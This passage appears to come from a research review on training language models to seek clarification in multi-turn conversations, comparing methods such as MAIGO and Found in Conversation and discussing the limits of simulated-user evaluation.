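Su and Healey measured separately whether models ask for clarification when they should and whether they then reach the right answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text in which some questions are ambiguous. After training, the models asked for clarification on about 70% of ambiguous turns, and their rate of answering clear questions directly fell by only 1 to 2 percentage points. But when they correctly asked, Llama reached the right final answer in only 28% of cases and Qwen in only 18%.

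Su and Healey conclude that interpreting the user's reply is now the main obstacle. Their test can't fully establish this, because if a model asks about the wrong thing, the simulated user replies only that the question is irrelevant, and the model never gets the missing fact. A fairer test of interpretation would give the model the correct question and reply, then ask for the answer.

Even so, the result fits the other evidence that the two failures have partly different causes. These models quickly learned to ask from examples, and Qwen3-1.7B quickly learned to wait from rewards, but in both cases the models improved much less at using the information afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B in *Found in Conversation*, learning to delay answering closed about 40% of the gap, and the rest closed only after training that directly targeted the final answer.

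### The gap that remains

The share of the gap that self-teaching closes varies widely:

| Method | Models and tasks | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
| *Found in Conversation* | Five models, mathematics | 75–100% |
| Single-turn anchors | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 62% |
| *MAIGO* | Qwen2.5-7B, four tasks | 50% |
| Intent-OPSD | Four models, four tasks | 34% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. *Found in Conversation* has an advantage because its results here cover only mathematics and count any correct attempt during the conversation, whereas Intent-Eval grades only the last reply. Methods also tend to score highest in the papers that introduce them. Single-turn anchors brought Qwen2.5-7B to 85.7% on sharded mathematics in the original paper, but to 77.0% in *MAIGO*'s comparison, which gave every method 100 training steps.

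The remaining gap could reflect a real limit or just too little training. *MAIGO* contains one hint that training matters. A single model trained on 25,600 examples from all four tasks averaged 68.3 in sharded conversations, two points more than the separate models, each trained on a smaller set. But its score on tool calls was still 31 points below its single-message score, so more examples of the same kind may not be enough.

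These models are all small, with 1.7 to 26 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how well the results carry over to leading assistants. Commercial models from late 2026 still have a large gap on Intent-Eval. Either their developers haven't adopted this sort of training or it works less well at that scale, and the companies publish too little to tell which.

The use of simulated users is another reason for doubt, especially about methods that teach a model to wait. In *Found in Conversation*, the user always returns with the next fact and the score depends only on eventually getting the right answer, so the model can put off answering four times in a row without lowering its score. The model also did well when the user gave false values and later corrected them, scoring 69.5% compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems without the false values, but that user was just as patient. Chang and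 colleagues found in their experiment that real people often never give every detail, so an assistant that waits for every detail could leave many users without an answer.
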